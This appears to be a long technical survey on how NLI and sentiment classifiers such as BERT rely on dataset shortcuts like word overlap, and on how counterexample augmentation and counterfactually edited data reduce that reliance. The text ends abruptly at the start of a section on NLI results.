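# Counterfactual data augmentation and debiasing against known shortcuts in language models

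## What a shortcut is and how reliance on one is measured

A shortcut, or cue, is a feature that predicts the correct label in the training data but does not determine the right answer. For example, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another may rely on how many words the two share, and a model that scores chatbot replies may rely on their length. Models can learn shortcuts because any feature that helps predict the right answer in the training examples can shape their behaviour. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the word for the decision rule that a model bases on such a feature, which does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions.

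Debiasing here means training a model to rely less on a known shortcut, one that someone has already identified and can describe. Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of training examples with one chosen property changed, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Other methods filter or reweight the data, or change the training objective. Researchers developed many of these methods on natural language inference, whose datasets contain cues that are easy to name, count and manipulate.

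### Natural language inference and the habits of crowdworkers

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives this example of a premise: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The premise entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock", is neutral towards "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

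The example comes from SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). To create the pairs, crowdworkers read a photo's caption and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced MNLI, which used much the same procedure with more varied premises, including fiction, letters and telephone speech. MNLI's training set has 392,702 pairs.

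Workers who write thousands of sentences to order fall into habits, and Gururangan and colleagues named the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. To contradict a caption, workers often negated it or said that the person in it was sleeping. They wrote neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a cause, and entailed ones by removing detail, such as replacing a guitar with an "instrument" or an exact number with "at least". The instructions may have contributed. Their sample entailed sentence for a caption about two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the words most strongly tied to entailment. Word overlap also became a cue, apparently because workers made entailed sentences by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral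 and contradictory ones.

A single word can be a strong clue to the label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured this with p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w), the share of a word's occurrences that fall under label l. In the SNLI hypotheses they examined, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. Contradictions also accounted for 88% of the occurrences of "sleeping" and 84% of those of "cat". The figure for "cat" is probably high because so many of the photographs described in SNLI show dogs.

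Because cues of this kind are in the hypothesis alone, a classifier can exploit them without seeing the premise. Poliak and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier that reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label yields 34.3%, and about 55% on MNLI, where guessing yields 35%. Gururangan and colleagues got similar figures (67% and roughly 53%) with a much simpler classifier that uses only words and word pairs. Of the ten NLI datasets that Poliak and colleagues tried, four gave the hypothesis-only model no advantage over guessing. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses crowdworkers had written from scratch. Such gains don't always come from artifacts. In one of the other datasets, the model correctly accepted a hypothesis saying roughly that some experts were sentient, which a reader could judge from ordinary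 knowledge of the world.

### HANS and its three heuristics

Overlap cues involve both sentences, so a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect them. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set for these cues built around three rules of thumb that a model might learn from MNLI.

| Heuristic | The premise supposedly entails | Pair for which this is wrong | MNLI training pairs for / against |
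|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made up of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

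Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap, so the heuristics and their counts in the table are nested. HANS has 30,000 pairs from 30 sentence templates, and the heuristics give the right answer for half of them. Any noun in the vocabulary can plausibly go with any verb, so a model cannot solve a pair by ruling out implausible sentences, such as one in which a book reads a student. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into one label, non-entailment.

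McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a leading pretrained language model at the time, on MNLI, where it scored 84%. On HANS, it correctly labelled 95% to 99% of the entailed pairs, depending on the heuristic, but 16% of the non-entailed pairs for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent.

Accuracy on HANS should therefore be read separately for entailed and non-entailed pairs. A model that always answers "entailment" scores exactly 50%, and BERT averages about 55%, but neither average shows that the errors fall on the non-entailed pairs. The average is also a poor measure of whether debiasing worked, since a model that just answers "non-entailment" more often will gain on non-entailed pairs and lose on entailed ones. Crowdworkers found HANS hard, with 76% accuracy overall, but they did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%). Accuracy can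 also vary widely within a single heuristic. Among the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, BERT got 39% right when the premise contained a conjunction ("the actor and the doctor") and 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object.

BERT's baseline HANS score also varies between laboratories. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports an average of 61% for the same size of BERT with ordinary training on MNLI, while the results in *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) imply about 52%. A claimed gain of a few points on HANS therefore needs support from several training runs. The weakness also depends partly on the model's age and pretraining. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more thorough pretraining, averaged 74% in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments without debiasing.

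### Why ordinary training adopts a cue

Standard training adjusts the parameters θ to minimise the average loss over the N training examples, (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i). A correct answer lowers this average by the same amount whether the model reached it through the meaning of the sentences or through their shared words. In MNLI, when all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, "entailment" is right for 2,158 pairs out of 2,419, or 89%. The 261 exceptions are less than 0.07% of the training set, so getting all of them wrong would barely lower a model's accuracy.

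Even those exceptions are weaker evidence against the heuristic than they seem. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify these correctly by learning that negation in only one sentence means contradiction, and still keep the heuristic.

BERT's failure is hard to explain by a lack of capacity, because other work had shown that the same model could match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subject from object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT most likely had the grammatical information, but that training on MNLI did too little to make it use that information for inference.

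He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, describe the problem in terms of probability. They assume that an input x has two parts, the cue b(x) and the meaning g(x), which are independent given the label y. The model is trained on data from a distribution p and later applied to data from a distribution q. The cue may be equally common in both, p(b) = q(b), and the meaning may relate to the label in the same way, p(g|y) = q(g|y), but the relation between cue and label differs, p(y|b) ≠ q(y|b). In-distribution accuracy is measured on data like p, such as MNLI's own test set, and out-of-distribution accuracy on data like q, such as HANS. Examples from p alone are not enough to identify which part of the input is b, so all methods for known shortcuts depend on somebody specifying it.

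### From a correlation in the data to a model's use of it

A cue can predict the label in a dataset without any given model relying on it. The hypothesis-only classifier shows that SNLI hypotheses contain cues to the label, but it never sees the premise, so it can't show whether models that see both sentences rely on those cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. A strong model at the time scored 93% on the easy part of SNLI and 73% on the hard part. The gap is consistent with full models using the same cues, though hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons.

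A more direct test is to change the input and see whether the prediction changes. The changed input is a counterfactual example, a minimally edited copy that differs in one chosen property. The prediction should change after a label-flipping edit, which changes the correct answer and leaves the rest of the text alone, but not after a label-preserving edit, which changes the shortcut and keeps the correct answer the same.

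Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, used label-flipping edits. They took SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only or bag-of-words model had classified correctly, kept each hypothesis word for word, and rewrote the premise by hand so that a different label became correct. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would get every edited pair wrong. RoBERTa followed the new premise in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, and in 42% for the sixth, from neutral to entailment. Its average accuracy on the edited pairs was about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, because RoBERTa clearly uses the premise but still gets about a quarter of these pairs wrong.

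Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea by replacing each premise with a random one from the same dataset, which nearly always makes "neutral" the right answer. They then counted how often a model changed its earlier prediction of entailment or contradiction. Models fine-tuned on MNLI did so between 47% and 82% of the time. The rate was 97% or more on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset with weaker cues. It was also above 97% on SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, even though a model that sees only part of the input does very well there. Models therefore rely on some strong correlations in the data but not others. Accuracy can't replace this measurement, because as GPT-3 received more worked examples in its prompt, its MNLI accuracy rose while its sensitivity to the premise fell from 93% to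 62%.

Each of these tests is specific to one kind of cue. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model relying only on word overlap could score almost perfectly on their test, because two random sentences share few words.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by editing it out of examples while keeping the label the same. Ravuru and Srivastava did this for ten candidate cues that their software found in MNLI. For each cue, one language model rewrote examples to remove it, a program confirmed that it was gone, and a second language model checked that the correct label had not changed. They measured Δp, the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue after the edit minus its probability before. Removing high word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by about 13 percentage points on average, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability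 of "contradiction" by about 8. BERT used nine of the ten cues, and RoBERTa used six.

The exception for both models was the cue most strongly correlated with its label: "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation does not guarantee that a model uses the cue. This evidence is limited, because the average shift for this cue was still about 7 points, close to the figure for negation. The cue occurs in just 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm an effect. Better evidence for the claim is that BERT uses three cues that RoBERTa does not.

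Editing cannot always isolate a feature's effect. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes irrelevant features, such as the name Spielberg in a film review, from features that are necessary but not sufficient for the right answer, such as negation in NLI. Deleting a name is harmless, but deleting "not" from "A woman is not taking money" reverses the sentence's meaning. An edit that keeps the label therefore has to rewrite the content as well ("A woman is giving her sticks away"), and a shift in the prediction may then come from the new words. Ravuru and Srivastava concede that their edits cannot hold everything else fixed. They also removed overlapping cues together, so each Δp is an upper bound on what a single cue contributes.

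Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. *Competency Problems* (2021) takes the strict view that in language understanding no single feature x_i should carry any information about the label, so p(y|x_i) should be uniform. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) compares this with a causal view, in which a correlation is spurious if it arises without a direct causal explanation. A dataset in which "not" favours contradiction at all needs correcting under the strict view, whereas under the causal view that depends on how the association arose.

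### Four levels of transfer

A method may reduce a model's reliance on a cue only for sentences like those in the repair data. Transfer is improvement on wordings, constructions or cues absent from that data, and it has four levels, ordered by their distance from the data.

1. The same cue in new wordings. A model that has trained on subject-object swaps with doctors and actors now meets them with other nouns and verbs, or in sentences that no template produced.
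2. Related cues. Training on lexical overlap pairs also helps with subsequence or constituent pairs, or with a grammatical construction missing from the repair data.
3. Unrelated cues. A repair aimed at word overlap also reduces reliance on give-away words in the hypothesis, which the hard part of MNLI can test.
4. Naturally different data. The model improves on text that other people wrote for other purposes, with no particular cue in mind.

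Level 4 requires carefully chosen data. SNLI and MNLI share a collection method and many artifacts, so a model that learns a shortcut from one can still score well on the other by using it.

The central question about every method is how far up these levels its repair reaches, and whether the repair causes cue substitution, in which reliance on the targeted cue falls but reliance on another rises. Gururangan and colleagues foresaw a simple version, in which deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of neutral or entailment instead. Utama and colleagues raised the same worry about debiasing methods in general, asking whether they improve a model's grasp of language or only bias it in other directions. Telling these outcomes apart requires measuring reliance on other cues before and after the repair, because a higher score on HANS is consistent with both.

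## Adding a few hundred examples that break the heuristic

The most direct way to stop a model from relying on a shortcut is to add counterexamples, which are training examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. MNLI has only 261 counterexamples to the lexical overlap heuristic, but a program can produce more by swapping the subject and object of ordinary sentences. If the model then scores higher on HANS, it may have started to use sentence structure, or it may only have learned to recognise the kind of sentence that researchers added.

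### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Challenge sets are test sets built to make models fail, and HANS is one of them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out why a model fails on one. They expose the model to a small part of the challenge set, much as a vaccine exposes a patient to a pathogen, and see how well it adapts. (Inoculation prompting, a more recent method for language models, is unrelated.)

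The model first trains on the original data. Its accuracy on the original test set minus its accuracy on the challenge test set is the performance gap. It then trains further on up to 1,000 challenge examples, stopping when its accuracy on held-out original data has not improved for five passes through the sample. Measuring accuracy on both test sets again can give three results:

- The gap closes, and accuracy on the original test set holds. The original training data probably lacked examples of this kind, and the model can learn from them.
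- Neither accuracy changes. The weakness probably lies in the model, which cannot adapt even after some exposure.
- Accuracy on the original test set falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, for example because their label proportions differ or because one has an artifact that the other lacks.

Liu and colleagues tried this on five challenge sets for NLI and one for reading comprehension. Their models were older than BERT. For NLI, they used ESIM, which processes words in order, and a decomposable attention model, which ignores word order.

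| Challenge set | What it changes | Effect of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Gap almost closes, original accuracy holds |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Gap almost closes, original accuracy holds |
| Spelling errors | Misspells a word | Little change in either |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" to the premise five times | Little change in either |
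| Numerical reasoning | Uses new pairs that compare quantities | Gap closes, original accuracy falls |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Adds a misleading sentence to the end of a passage | About 60% of the gap closes, original accuracy falls |

With 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI, ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap on the word overlap and negation sets. The word overlap set is an easier test than its name suggests. Its added phrase lowers the overlap between the two sentences without changing the label, so a model can pass by learning to ignore that phrase, whereas HANS requires attention to word order.

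A model can close the gap without learning the skill the set is meant to test. ESIM closed it on the numerical set with 100 examples, which seems far too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules classify 82% of the set correctly. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. ESIM had probably learned a few such rules. Similarly, a model can improve on Adversarial SQuAD by ignoring the end of the passage, because the misleading sentence always comes last.

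Pretrained models can also lose accuracy on the original task. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) examined RoBERTa models that judge statements about tables. Inoculation with 100 to 300 edited examples improved accuracy on the harder edited test examples but reduced it on the original test sets.

### Adding HANS-like examples to MNLI

McCoy and colleagues added far more examples when they introduced HANS. They generated 30,000 new pairs using the same 30 sentence types as HANS, without reusing any of its pairs, and added them to MNLI before training, which made it about 8% larger. BERT then scored 100%, after rounding, on entailed and non-entailed pairs for all three heuristics, and its MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84%. The decomposable attention model still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, since many of them depend on word order, and its MNLI accuracy fell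 from 72% to 66%.

BERT could have achieved its score by memorising the templates. To test this, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, each time withholding six of the 30 types from training and testing the model on those six. Some results suggest real transfer. BERT correctly rejected 84% of pairs such as "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "The artists saw the authors", up from 8% without any added examples. It also accepted 96% of the matching pairs with "Certainly", so it had not simply begun to reject every sentence that opens with an adverb.

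Other results no longer look like transfer once the entailed pairs are counted. In one run, BERT correctly rejected every withheld pair of the type "Unless the senators ran, …" and "The senators ran", but it accepted only 3% of the withheld pairs with "Because", for which the correct answer is entailment. It had apparently learned to answer "non-entailment" for both. Similarly, when the training data included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, accuracy on entailed passives fell to 0%, from 100% before any augmentation.

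The improvement also carried over to a new construction and new words, but mostly for short sentences. McCoy and colleagues tested the model on a dataset from another laboratory, whose sentence pairs reverse a comparison between, for instance, a cat and a dog. HANS contains no comparisons and uses different vocabulary. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. They suggest that this is because most HANS sentences are short.

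### Two explanations for BERT's failure

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) used far fewer examples to test two explanations of why BERT fails on HANS.

The missed connection hypothesis, which McCoy and colleagues had already favoured, is that BERT represents the relevant syntax but did not learn from MNLI to use it for inference. If so, a small number of counterexamples from one construction should fix the problem and improve performance on other constructions too. The representational inadequacy hypothesis is that BERT's pretrained representations lack some of the necessary syntax. BERT would then have to learn how each construction affects inference from scratch, which would take more examples and produce little transfer. Both hypotheses can be true, for different constructions.

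Min and colleagues generated their counterexamples from MNLI with two transformations. Inversion (INV) swaps the subject and object of a sentence, which usually changes its meaning. Passivisation (PASS) rewrites a sentence in the passive and keeps its meaning. In the most successful design, they replaced the original premise with the original hypothesis.

| New pair | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
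| h → INV(h) | Non-entailment | The detective followed the suspect. → The suspect followed the detective. |
| h → PASS(h) | Entailment | The detective followed the suspect. → The suspect was followed by the detective. |
| h → PASS(INV(h)) | Non-entailment | The detective followed the suspect. → The detective was followed by the suspect. |

In the other design, they kept the original premise p and changed only the hypothesis, for example from p → h to p → INV(h). They made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 pairs and added each set separately to MNLI. They trained BERT five times on each combination, or 15 times for the best strategy. Some labels are wrong, since "The buyer met the seller" does suggest that the seller met the buyer.

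Many of the new sentences are also absurd, such as "A lot of noise made the carriage", and absurdity could become a new cue. Kim, Malon and Kadav met this problem in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* (2018) when they added passive sentences to SNLI with the subject and object reversed. After training on these, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis could identify 96% of them, because a sentence like "A man is being worn by a hat" is clearly false even without a premise. Min and colleagues' inversions may have the same flaw, but it cannot explain their gains on HANS, where every sentence is plausible with its nouns in either order.

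### What subject-object inversion changed

Inversion with the original hypothesis as premise was the best strategy by a wide margin. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent, averaged over training runs.

| HANS pairs | MNLI only | +101 | +405 | +1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-entailed** | | | | |
| Lexical overlap, all types | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| – subject-object swap | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
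| – prepositional phrase | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| – relative clause | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| – conjunction | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
| – passive | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| Subsequence | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| Constituent | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| **Entailed** | | | | |
| Lexical overlap | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 99 | 84 | 85 |
| Constituent | 99 | 98 | 97 | 97 |

With 405 added pairs, about 0.1% of the size of MNLI, BERT stopped making errors on subject-object swaps and made most of its improvement on other types of lexical overlap. Tripling the number of added pairs had a moderate and inconsistent effect. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% throughout.

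The gains on relative clauses and prepositional phrases are the main evidence for the missed connection hypothesis. BERT learned from the inverted sentences that "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not entail "The banker called the tourists", though inversion was the only transformation in the added data. To test whether BERT only needed to learn that words without their order are not enough for an inference, Min and colleagues ran a control condition in which they randomly shuffled the words of both sentences and assigned a random label. With this data, accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs was between 19% and 35%, no better than without augmentation.

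But BERT's accuracy fell from 96% to 77% on entailed overlap pairs, where the heuristic gives the right answer. All the added inversions combine high word overlap with non-entailment, so some of the gain may come from BERT answering "non-entailment" more often. Still, average accuracy across entailed and non-entailed lexical overlap pairs rose from 62% to 75% with the largest set, so BERT did get better at telling them apart. For subsequence pairs, the average rose only from 52% to 54%, so losses on entailed pairs cancelled most of the gain on non-entailed ones.

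Results on passives were even worse, with accuracy on non-entailed passives reaching 13% with the largest set while accuracy on entailed ones dropped from 100% to 67%, so the average fell from about 50% to 40%. Training on passives did not help either, as the largest passivisation set left accuracy on the non-entailed ones at 1%. Min and colleagues suggest that the word "by" may lead the model to attend to word order only when such a marker is present. They think passives are probably a case of representational inadequacy, which many more examples might repair. That would fit the earlier experiment, in which 30,000 HANS-like pairs were enough for BERT to get passives right.

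Mixing the two transformations reduced the loss of accuracy on entailed pairs. With 405 added pairs, including some entailed passives, BERT got 64% of non-entailed overlap pairs and 92% of entailed ones right. Its average on HANS was 65%, compared with 63% for the same number of inversions alone and 57% without augmentation. The mixed set was less effective than inversions alone on non-entailed pairs, which Min and colleagues treat as the main measure, but accuracy was more balanced between the two kinds of pair. Training against a bias-only model had already produced averages of 66% to 69%.

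These experiments measured accuracy only on MNLI and HANS. They show some transfer to new wordings and related constructions, but they can't show whether BERT came to rely more or less on other cues, such as give-away words in the hypothesis.

### Longer sentences and unfamiliar numbers

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) had already asked whether a model that passes a challenge set after inoculation has learned the phenomenon or only the dataset. They generated large sets of examples for two kinds of inference and varied one property at a time between training and test data.

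The first kind concerns verbs such as "bake" and "lend", which allow both "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". The entailed hypotheses switched from one form to the other or left out the recipient, and the contradictory ones left out the thing given. For example, a premise saying that allies had promised to lend Italy some land was paired with the contradictory hypothesis that they had promised to lend Italy. Before inoculation, BERT got nearly 100% of the entailed pairs and 2% of the contradictory ones right, as expected of a model that relies on word overlap. After inoculation with 4,000 examples, it got about 90% of the contradictory pairs right, and its accuracy on MNLI fell by about two percentage points.

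This repair carried over to new verbs with almost no loss, but less well to more complex sentences. Models trained on short, simple sentences did worse on long ones with deeply embedded verbs than models trained on complex sentences did. All of the models handled simple test sentences easily. McCoy and colleagues' weak result on long comparisons fits this pattern. A repair set for a syntactic shortcut therefore seems to need varied sentence structures more than varied vocabulary.

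The second kind of inference involved numbers: if there are three apples on a table, there are more than two. Inoculation appeared to work here too at first, though it took about 10,000 examples and lowered the MNLI score by up to 6.5 points. Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on other ranges. Even after 20,000 examples, its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299 stayed below 70% and seemed to have levelled off. They concluded that the model had mostly memorised how particular pairs of numbers compare. The test on new numbers therefore suggested a weakness in the model, rather than the gap in MNLI that its success on familiar numbers would have indicated under the original criterion.

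### How many counterexamples are enough

In Min and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred counterexamples produced most of the improvement that adding counterexamples could achieve. Whether a few hundred is enough elsewhere depends on the task and on what the model already represents.

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) studied this in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, using an artificial task in which they controlled both the shortcut and the right answer. The inputs were sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2, and the intended feature, which always determined the label, was one of four others, such as whether the first and last numbers were the same. In the initial 200,000 training examples, the shortcut and the intended feature were either both present or both absent, so a small neural network trained from scratch could do well using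 the shortcut alone.

They then added two types of counterexample. Cue-only examples contain the cue without the intended feature, like a HANS pair with complete word overlap and no entailment. Feature-only examples contain the intended feature without the cue, like an entailed pair that shares few words. Templates can easily produce cue-only examples, but feature-only examples usually require human writers.

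Adding cue-only examples improved accuracy on new cue-only examples (a regression coefficient of 0.37) but had no significant effect on feature-only ones (0.03). When there were at most about 2,000 counterexamples of either type, or 1% of the data, adding more tended to raise accuracy on some kinds of input and lower it on others. Jha and colleagues interpret this as the network switching from one cue-based rule to another. For example, it might stop treating the absence of the number 2 as a sign of label 0 and start treating it as a sign of label 1. Accuracy rose on all kinds of input together only with more counterexamples, and this requires the network to use the intended feature.

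The hardest feature was two identical neighbours anywhere in the sequence. With this feature, the network could learn to ignore the cue and still fail to use the intended feature properly. When feature-only examples made up about 1% of the data, adding cue-only ones sometimes made things worse. Jha and colleagues suspect the network had found other patterns that worked only in training, such as particular pairs of adjacent numbers. This would be cue substitution, which a test limited to cue-only examples could miss.

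Non-entailed HANS pairs are cue-only examples in this sense, and Min and colleagues' largest set was well below 1% of the size of MNLI. But the comparison is imperfect because most entailed pairs in MNLI do not have complete word overlap, so MNLI already has many examples of the type that was scarce in the artificial task. BERT also starts with pretrained knowledge of language, which the small network lacked.

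Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured how much that starting point matters. They proposed that a model's use of the intended feature t over a cue s depends on the share of training examples that contain the cue without the feature, and on relative extractability, MDL(s) / MDL(t). MDL, or minimum description length, is the number of bits needed to transmit the values of a feature to someone who has the model's representations. It is low when a classifier can learn the feature quickly and accurately, so a low ratio means the intended feature is much harder to extract than the cue.

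In artificial data like Jha and colleagues', a ratio of about 1.3 was enough for the network to reach zero error with only 0.1% counterexamples. With a ratio of 0.001, the network could still fail when counterexamples made up a large share of the data. Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned several models, including BERT and RoBERTa, to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 datasets with different combinations of cue and grammatical rule. The more extractable the rule was after pretraining, the fewer counterexamples the models needed.

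Further pretraining has a similar effect. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of text. Nearly all the models could represent both the linguistic and the surface features, but given the same number of disambiguating examples, those with more pretraining relied more on the linguistic ones. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that extractability also matters when models are trained with rewards rather than by ordinary fine-tuning.

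Given these findings, Min and colleagues' two hypotheses can be placed at opposite ends of a scale of how easily a model can extract the relevant feature. Under the missed connection hypothesis, the feature is easy to extract, so a few hundred counterexamples are enough. Under the representational inadequacy hypothesis, it is hard to extract or missing, and even thousands may not suffice. This could explain why performance improved on relative clauses but not on passives, though Min and colleagues did not measure how easily the model could extract either feature.

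### Variation between training runs

HANS scores vary so much between training runs that a model can appear repaired by chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. On non-entailed overlap pairs, it ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points.

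Min and colleagues used these 100 runs as their baseline, so it is possible to check which of their gains exceed the natural variation.

| Non-entailed HANS pairs | Range over 100 runs without augmentation | Mean with 1,215 inversions |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all types | 5–55% | 73% |
| – subject-object swap | 0–66% | 100% |
| – prepositional phrase | 4–76% | 89% |
| – relative clause | 9–67% | 83% |
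| – passive | 0–4% | 13% |
| Subsequence | 1–14% | 23% |
| Constituent | 3–24% | 18% |

In every row except the last, the average augmented model did better than the best of the 100 ordinary ones, so the gains on relative clauses and prepositional phrases are unlikely to be luck. The gain on constituent pairs is much less certain. Differences between the weaker strategies are also uncertain, because with a standard deviation of 12 points, the mean of five runs has a standard error of about 5. Min and colleagues also drew each augmentation set only once, so all the runs for a given strategy and size used the same added sentences and don't show how much the results depend on which sentences were drawn.

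The variation between runs is evidence about the two hypotheses. One of the 100 runs got 66% of the subject-object swaps right without any added counterexamples. Since all the runs started from the same pretrained weights, those weights must have contained much of the information needed, and ordinary training on MNLI sometimes led the model to use it. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), citing work by Juneja and colleagues, reports that the runs that did relatively well on overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. In other words, training settled on two distinct kinds of solution with similar MNLI accuracy. A small set of counterexamples may work by making the better kind more likely. For passives, there was no such solution to favour, since none of the 100 runs got more than 4% of the non-entailed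 ones right.

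## Counterfactual edits that change the label

A program can swap a subject and an object, but it has no simple rule for turning a negative film review into a positive one. A more general way to produce counterexamples is to pay people to edit training examples until a different label becomes correct. If the editors change only what they must, any cue in the rest of the text appears with both labels and no longer predicts the label. Training data that includes such edits of its own examples is called counterfactually augmented data (CAD). Nobody has to identify the cue in advance, because the editors only need to find the part of the text that determines the label.

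### What the editors did

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to revise film reviews and NLI pairs. For the reviews, workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the text coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. Half of the original reviews, all from IMDb, were positive and half were negative. Two workers revised each review, and the researchers rejected about 2% of the revisions and kept one per review. The resulting training set contained 1,707 original reviews, each paired with its revision.

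Some edits were very small. In a review that described one of the "worst" scenes in any sports film and gave 3 stars out of 10, the editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and 3 stars to 8. Other editors put words of praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. When two editors revised the same review, they both changed only about a quarter of the positions that either of them changed.

For NLI, workers created four new pairs from each SNLI pair. They rewrote the hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels, and kept the premise unchanged. In a separate task, workers rewrote the premise twice and kept the hypothesis. For example, the premise "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise" contradicts "The man has no glasses". Workers changed this hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" for entailment and "The man wears bifocals" for neutral. Three other workers checked each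 new pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The final training set had about 1,670 original pairs and 6,660 revised ones. A revision took about four minutes for an NLI sentence and five for a review, and the whole collection cost nearly $10,800.

### Accuracy on original and revised examples

The table gives the percentage accuracy of BERT and a support vector machine (SVM) on original and revised test reviews. The SVM here is a linear classifier that ignores word order.

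| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 original and revised | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

Trained on original reviews alone, the SVM did no better than guessing on the revised ones. It had learned to treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one, although both words describe a genre. Editors had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data they occur about equally often with both labels, and the SVM stopped using them. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which have the same number of reviews. With CAD, each model lost between one and two points on original reviews, but on revised reviews BERT gained 9 points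 and the SVM gained 33.

The revised test reviews came from the same editing process as the revised training reviews, so a model could also do well on them by learning how editors write. BERT could tell revised reviews from original ones 77% of the time. Reviews and posts from other websites are a better test and belong to the fourth level of transfer, naturally different data. BERT scored higher on these when trained on CAD than when trained on the same number of original reviews: 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% against 79.3% on Twitter posts, and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews. Across five types of model and these three test sets, CAD did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

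The NLI results for BERT are less clear.

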